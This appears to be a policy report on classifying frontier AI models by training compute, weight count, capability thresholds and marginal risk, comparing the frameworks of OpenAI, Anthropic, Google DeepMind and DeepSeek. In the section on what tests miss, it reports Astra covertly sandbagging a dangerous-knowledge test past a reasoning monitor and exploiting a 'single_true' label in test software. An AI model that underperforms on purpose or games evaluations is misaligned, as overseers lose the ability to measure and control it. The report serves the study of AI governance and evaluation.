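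| US export control 4E091 | 10²⁶, with exclusions | Licence to export the weights | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | In force |

None of the measures now in force requires an export licence because of a model's training compute. The US government can still restrict particular models in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used unpublished letters to limit foreign access to two Anthropic models.

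### Models that compute misjudges

Distilled models are hard to classify by training compute because most of the computation goes into a different model. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model, to improve much smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a model of 32 billion weights would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/26,000 of the smallest allowance for further training under 4E091. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with little change in its recorded compute.

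The rules for counting compute can make a large difference to a model's total. A company might train a model with 50 billion weights from scratch on 5 trillion tokens, all written by a model with a trillion weights. Training the small model would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text would take two operations per weight for each token, or 10²⁵ in total. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training, which would put the small model just over the European threshold, at 1.15 × 10²⁵. Under 4E091, the company could have argued that writing the text was part of collecting the data, which would leave only the 1.5 × 10²⁴. Neither method counts the compute used to train the large model. A company that bought the text through an API might not know how big the large model was.

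Small specialised models can also fall far below the general thresholds. A protein model with a billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of sequence data, would use 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is below even the 2023 order's threshold for biology, and the model has too few weights to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The biology threshold did cover some larger models, such as ESM3, a protein model for which the American company EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ operations. But it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so if a developer mixed those sequences into a larger collection of ordinary text, the threshold would be 10²⁶ instead. Capability tests are needed to determine what such models can do for a weapon-maker.

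Training compute also does not measure how much computation a user uses to run the model. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and users can run a model many times and keep the best result. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and the user repeats this a thousand times, the total is 10¹⁹, or 100,000 times as much. On hard problems in mathematics and programming, where the user can check the answers, this extra computation can let the same model solve problems it would otherwise fail.

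Even among one company's flagship models, more training compute doesn't always mean more ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, thinks GPT-5 used less training compute, based on estimates because OpenAI had not published the figures. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found it more productive to give a smaller model extra training in reasoning than to enlarge the initial training run again. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary.

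A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which gives regulators a reason to lower the threshold. They also have a reason to raise it, because companies with growing budgets will train more models above it, including models that are no longer unusual.

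### Counting weights instead

A customs official could check the number of weights from the file alone, and China's draft export rules include a threshold of two trillion weights. But the number of weights doesn't show how much training they have had. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compared two models with similar training compute. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests. A threshold of 100 billion weights would have covered only Gopher.

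Many newer models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It has more weights than Llama 3.1 405B but used less than a tenth of the training compute, which puts it below the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. Ranking the two models by weight count gives the right order, but partly by luck, since developers can add weights that contribute little.

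A threshold based on the number of weights is also easier to avoid. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, or remove some weights from a finished one. Removing weights doesn't reduce the compute already used in training, so a compute threshold would still apply. Compute is generally the better guide to ability, and the weight count is more useful for checking what a developer has declared.

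### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are most defensible as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be too expensive. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts almost every university, start-up and hobbyist, and the companies it covers can afford the tests. Those companies also know their compute budget in advance, so they can secure their computers before the weights exist, whereas a test of the finished model would come too late for that.

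Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to miss much of the danger. The distilled and biological models support her argument. They are less of a problem when regulators have another way to catch what a threshold misses, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below it. But that power only helps if somebody notices the model in time, and a small developer has no duty to notify the Commission that it has trained one.

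Training compute is accurate enough to justify a closer look at a model, but blocking an export requires better evidence of what the model can do, because misclassifying a harmless model then has more serious consequences. If a harmless model crosses the European threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and can ask for the classification to be lifted. Under 4E091, a harmless model above the threshold could have faced a presumption that the government would refuse its export to most of the world.

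## Classifying models by what they can do

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter protections or limits on release. Unlike a compute threshold, it can cover cheap and expensive models alike. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it recommends for routine work such as copying invoices into accounting software. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI claims that Terra matches its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI rated both models Critical, its highest level of cyber capability.

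The 2023 US executive order also named dangerous abilities, but had to rely on compute as an interim criterion. Developers have since written their own thresholds. Anthropic describes the principle behind its policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company should introduce stricter protections.

### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns this principle into a procedure. The company starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets formal thresholds only for harms that are plausible, measurable, not possible in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology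 and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory skills, especially the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up by doing experiments and rarely write down. Its researchers therefore test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. They set an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, often the score of a strong human expert.

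Passing this mark does not automatically mean that a model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

A model at the High level needs adequate protections before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what protections would be adequate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

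### The levels side by side

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the version of CB-2 that took effect in May 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the table paraphrases them from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

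| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
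| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
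| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad instruction |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help the person would not otherwise have had. OpenAI's High level and CB-1 are similar, since both concern a person with basic training and a weapon that already exists. The upper levels differ more, because a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by helping an expert, while CB-2 now requires it to replace one.

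The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams that already had experts. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called the change to this threshold a clarification, while Anthropic (2026) describes it as a revision meant to track the threat more closely. If the paraphrase is accurate, the new threshold sounds harder to meet, so a model might have crossed the old one but not the new one. A company can make such a change by itself, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs its members' consensus to alter a list entry.

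These definitions use words such as "meaningful" and "severe", which leave room for judgement, and only the tests include numbers.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High level in biology.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
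| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' answers. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score that only the best fifth of them reached. For the tacit-knowledge test, it used the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

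Refusals complicate the scoring because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, below the threshold of 48 (80%). Counting its refusals and partial refusals as correct adds 16 and brings the total to 54. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions instead, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. Both methods involve guessing how the model would have answered.

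Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI noted that two of the tests may now be too easy to distinguish between strong models.

All four tests use written questions. To find out whether good answers help people do laboratory work, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Some could use language models, and the others had only ordinary internet resources. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled a procedure for making a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of those with language models (about four people) completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of the others (about five people).

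The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful amount of help from the models. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference could be due to chance. In a combined analysis, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success and an increase large enough to be alarming.

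The trial is still the best direct evidence on the question that High and CB-1 address. It suggests that expert-level answers do not make novices competent virologists within a few weeks. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and Astra came out more than a year later. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology measure whether a model can help design something new. One test asks it to rank 1,100 variants of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy by how well they package DNA. Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600 (a perfect score would be 1). It also missed the thresholds on the other three design tests. These thresholds are less firmly grounded than those for High because there is no group of human experts to compare with. OpenAI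 based them largely on internal discussion and outside expert opinion, and calls three of the four difficult to set.

### Small models that design proteins and genomes

Many specialised biological models are small enough to fall below the general compute thresholds, but some outperform Astra at the tasks they were built for. In one of OpenAI's older tests, Astra designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to particular proteins, and its designs were compared with those from Ledidi, a free program built for this purpose. Astra beat Ledidi in only 11.27% of 550 tasks. OpenAI judged the designs using another model's predictions, so the result may not hold in a laboratory, and OpenAI has retired the test partly for this reason.

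In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. In the laboratory, 16 of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Even so, the work shows that a model far smaller than Astra can help design a functioning virus, a capability that none of the four troubleshooting tests would reveal.

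A design model is of little use to someone who can't choose a sensible goal, make the DNA and test the result. It therefore mainly affects what experts can do, so CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level are more relevant to it than CB-1 or High.

General models may narrow this gap by operating the specialised ones. For one of the Critical tests, OpenAI gave Astra access to Evo and other biological models as tools. SecureBio asked versions of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rebuild biological models from published papers. Over six tasks, the Astra version reached 83% of the published performance and the Sol version 69%. If a general model can rebuild a specialised one from its description, controlling the specialised model's weights will be less effective. Rating each model separately may also understate what a general model and a specialised one can do together. Regulators can add up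 A/D ratios for radioactive sources, but no comparable formula exists for models.

### Cyberattack tests

Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity because a model can attack actual computers in a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows what a model can do to a weakly defended company, but not whether it could take over a better-defended one, such as a bank.

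OpenAI's Critical level concerns much harder targets. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as the first model at the Critical level and judged its protections sufficient for release.

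Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's V8 JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score was weaker evidence than it first appeared, because Astra's training data probably included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unreported flaws.

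In a further test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard tools. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

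Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more qualified conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This casts doubt on whether Astra meets a definition that requires success against "many hardened" systems.

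The two sets of results may be consistent, because OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 parallel copies of itself, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. "Hardened" also has no agreed meaning. Together, the tests clearly show a large increase in ability, but they support the Critical label less clearly, because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

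### Nuclear and radiological tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats nuclear and radiological capability as a "research category", an area OpenAI studies without setting formal High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed for a working weapon is classified and that a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The assessment of Astra therefore includes scores for biology, cyber and self-improvement but none for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as a single category.

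Tests with public information are possible but limited. OpenAI tested o1, a 2024 model, with multiple-choice questions on nuclear and radiological knowledge, but cautioned in its system card that it could not assess the whole process of developing a weapon without classified information. Governments can test models more thoroughly. NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and helped the company build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, but outsiders cannot check the classified part of that work.

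Radiological weapons such as dirty bombs require much less secret knowledge than nuclear bombs, so the main obstacle is usually getting the radioactive source. A high score on a physics test would therefore be little evidence that a model makes the source easier to get.

### What a test can miss

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, more time or further training. Every test result depends on how well testers do this. AISI's researchers found that giving models ten times as many tokens improved their performance in simulated networks by up to 59%. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts, but it believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

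A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's abilities, and OpenAI treats it as one. Its framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. These measures help, but they can't account for methods invented after release. A margin of safety would also help. Anthropic's first policy called for tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later found that its methods could not predict abilities that confidently.

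Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In another biology test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one because a label in the test software contained the words "single_true".

Unlike uranium, a model might deliberately do badly when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. To see whether they could detect it, OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, though the same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag,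 not that it tends to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

### Developers as their own examiners

The companies that set these thresholds also choose the tests, interpret the results and sell the models. A Critical rating can delay a release, so a developer has a financial reason to avoid one. But a rating that sounds dangerous can also advertise a security product, which may give the developer a reason to want it.

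Outside testers reduce this problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's system card includes Irregular's results even though they complicate the card's conclusion. But under the framework, OpenAI commits to independent tests only when it thinks they are warranted, available and feasible, and its leadership makes the final decision. AISI also examined how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, but it had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent.

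Developers can defend self-assessment on practical grounds. They have the weights, versions that don't refuse requests, and engineers who know how to draw out a model's full abilities. An outside body with less access could easily miss abilities that the developer would find.

Rules that a company writes for itself can also easily become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that the company wanted to develop the framework further. When Terra received its rating that October, Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version.

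Precautionary ratings make the labels harder to interpret, because "High" can mean either that a model has a dangerous ability or that its developer couldn't rule one out. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, after scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in about three months. Astra's High rating in biology is also precautionary.

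A company deciding on protections can tolerate this ambiguity, because unnecessary filters annoy customers while missing ones could contribute to an attack. The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity is similarly cautious. An export official should be more careful, because if a High rating automatically triggered a licence requirement, a company could avoid it by rating its models less cautiously.

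### One rating for a general-purpose model

Astra is rated Critical in cyber, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. A control list could have a separate entry for each kind of danger, but it would still have to deal with good and bad uses of the same ability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a model built for security work to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker has begun to fix them, but an attacker would want the same list. OpenAI offers that model only to vetted customers, but it sells Terra, which is also rated Critical, to the public with extra protections. The rating describes what a model could do without protections, so it doesn't determine who may use the model.

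Another approach is to rate general ability with one number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their protections were adequate before a model passed a limit. OpenAI favours basing the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

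Perplexity = (1 ÷ probability the model gives to the text)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Like enrichment, perplexity is a continuous quantity that a computer can calculate without expert judges, but it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits the sentence into 6 tokens and the other into 12, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

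A regulator could correct for this by measuring per letter and requiring everyone to use the same secret text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of prediction would not show whether a model can answer questions about virology or only about case law.

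### Closeness to a weapon, or harm?

OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 measure closeness to a weapon, as the IAEA's categories of nuclear material do. But the IAEA's conversion times assume a well-prepared state, while High and CB-1 assume a novice. A model could save a trained virologist months but save a novice very little time, because the novice would still fail at the lab work. CB-2 and the first part of OpenAI's Critical level in biology are meant to cover experts.

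The Critical level in cyber is closer to the scale for radioactive sources, because the model can do the damage itself. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also includes economic damage, which the IAEA's source categories leave out. But the level describes an ability, not losses, so two models that can break into the same systems get the same rating, even if one is far cheaper to run and could attack many more victims.

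Google DeepMind's wording combines closeness and harm, because expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. For example, a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by one percentage point would add 1,000 expected deaths, while a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by ten points would add 100. The first model would add more expected harm even though the second would bring its user closer to a working weapon. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities.

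The thresholds for AI research concern how quickly a model could help produce more capable models, rather than how close it is to a weapon or how much harm it could do. The nearest nuclear comparison is therefore the output of an enrichment plant. Anthropic's AI research threshold is much harder to check than a count of centrifuges. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

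## Classifying models by what is already available

A capability test can show that a model would help someone break into a hospital's network, but not whether keeping the model off the internet would protect the hospital. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the intruder can use that one instead. Marginal risk takes this into account:

Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

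Suppose a hospital has a 4% chance of a serious attack each year with the tools now in circulation, and a new open-weight model would raise that chance to 4.1%. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, even if it could carry out the whole attack by itself. If nobody had already published anything comparable, the chance might have started at 1%, and the same model would have added 3.1 points. A rating based on marginal risk can therefore change without any change to the model's weights.

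### Foreign availability in export law

Export officials have used a similar argument for decades. US export regulations call it foreign availability. To make such a finding, the Commerce Department must establish that a source outside the United States supplies a product of comparable quality, that the restricted country can get it, and that the supply is large enough to make the American control ineffective. Such a control costs American companies sales without denying the buyer a comparable product.

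In July 1989, the department used a finding of this kind to lift licensing requirements on a class of desktop computers that the Soviet bloc could buy elsewhere. The Defense Department objected. The president could keep a control in place for national security despite such a finding, but the government was then expected by law to negotiate with the other supplying countries to cut off the alternative source. Congress kept the underlying reasoning in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which describes unilateral controls on items widely available abroad as generally less effective.

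Published weights easily meet the supply condition because one upload can serve everyone, whereas a foreign machine-tool factory may have a waiting list. Comparable quality is harder to establish. Officials in 1989 could compare processors and memory, but two models with the same average score may differ greatly in their ability to write attack code. The short-lived 4E091 control, which exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, used general benchmarks to make that comparison.

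### The 2024 debate over open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, made marginal risk central to the argument about open models. They complained that researchers often showed a model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine would help as much. Under their framework, an analyst first identifies a threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

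They applied this framework to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing and biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of its steps. They saw little added risk from open models in the automated discovery of software flaws at the time, but clearer evidence of it in the production of sexual images of real people without their consent, so the framework does not always favour release. The later randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory by Hong and colleagues is a good example of the comparison the framework requires, because its control group had the ordinary internet.

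NTIA used the same idea in its July 2024 report, which President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the publication of weights, but did not rule out future restrictions either. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, judge it against indicators set in advance, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

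The method has held up better than that conclusion. Models now get so much further in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack that a 2024 finding of low marginal cyber risk is little help in classifying a model today.

Closed developers also use comparisons with rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

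### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy that uses what is already available to decide how it releases its models. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) cites the company's description of the policy as an internal framework, so DeepSeek is applying the rules to itself. The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
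- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are not on the list.

In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with reference models and assigns a level from L1 to L3. The table combines accounts from 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A "red line" is a limit on the risk DeepSeek will accept.

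| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
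| L3 | Equal to or above the world frontier | Red-line analysis showing an adequate margin of safety, an internal record of it, and committee approval |

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 observes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep safety commitments of this kind when they conflict with commercial interests. Outsiders would have particular trouble checking this at L3, because the record of the safety margin is internal.

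DeepSeek assesses a download separately from a website or API because the downloaded weights do not include the filters on its servers. 刘 describes testing without those filters as a requirement for every model that DeepSeek plans to publish, while IT之家 lists it only under L2. The broader requirement makes more sense, since anyone who downloads an L1 model also gets it without the filters.

The levels are relative to other models, but the red lines are supposed to limit risk itself. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears*, DeepSeek describes the red lines as prudential commitments that rest on expert judgement and will change as that judgement develops. They are not numerical limits like the 20% line for uranium. The company also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people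 but shows no tendency to do so presents a different risk from one that does, even if both score the same on a test of ability.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The L2 band covers the gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier. Researchers usually express that gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The difference between the two estimates is too small to show a lasting trend, especially as a single strong release can move the average.

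Open models lag further behind closed ones in cyber than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in October 2026 that the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute has put the lag in cyber at four to seven months. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, so the general index understates the lag in at least one area besides cyber.

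When DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026, it claimed to lead open models in coding and mathematics and estimated that it was about three to six months behind the best closed models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. That estimate deserves some caution because a company has an interest in appearing close to the frontier.

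In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. These results don't measure the gap between open and closed models, because CAISI was comparing countries and one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. All seven models are also now old.

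CAISI also tested how readily the models comply with harmful requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most resistant model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An attacker may get more from a slightly weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses. This difference matters most in comparisons with closed models, because users can train the refusals out of any open model.

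A single figure can't show whether one model is an adequate substitute for another. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap between open and closed models as one distance hides which abilities the models cover. DeepSeek avoids part of this problem by comparing models separately in each area, but "cyberattacks" still includes skills as different as writing a convincing phishing email and breaking out of a browser.

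These lags also suggest how long a rating might last. If open models stay about four months behind, a model at today's frontier of general ability will have an open-weight equal in roughly four months, even if its developer never publishes its weights. For cyber ability, it would take about half a year.

### One model, several ratings

Suppose a developer follows DeepSeek's policy and tests a new model in all four areas. Partway through the review, a rival publishes the weights of a stronger model. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. Using one score per area is a simplification, since DeepSeek also considers a model's tendencies.

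| Area | New model | World frontier | Best open model before | Level before | Best open model after | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 50 | L2 | 65 | L1 |
| Chemistry and biology | 70 | 70 | 55 | L3 | 68 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 60 | 45 | L1 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 58 | 70 | 50 | L2 | 60 | L1 |

Before the rival's release, the new model is rated L1 for manipulation, L2 for cyber and loss of control, and L3 for chemistry and biology. One L3 rating blocks publication unless the developer can document a margin of safety. The rival's release lowers both L2 ratings to L1, because anyone who wants those abilities can now download a stronger model. The L3 rating stays because the rival scored only 68 in chemistry and biology.

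Next, a closed developer launches a service that scores 80 in chemistry and biology. This raises the frontier from 70 to 80 and moves the new model from L3 to L2. The new model's developer still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but no longer needs the documented safety margin required at L3. If the rival later publishes weights that score 72, the new model will be at L1 in every area, and its developer can publish it after the ordinary evaluations.

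The fall from L2 to L1 fits the logic of marginal risk, but the fall from L3 to L2 does not, because the new closed service does not add a more dangerous model to those people can already download. A filtered service that can close a user's account is a poor substitute for weights that the user can alter in private. DeepSeek could still defend the rule, since people know least about the dangers of frontier models and other developers' experience with a stronger model may reduce that uncertainty.

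### When every step is small

The 4% chance in the hospital example could itself result from earlier releases. If the chance began at 1% and thirty models each added 0.1 percentage points, each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but together they would have quadrupled the chance. Limiting how much each release adds therefore does not limit the total. NTIA's warning against citing one unsafe model to justify another applies here.

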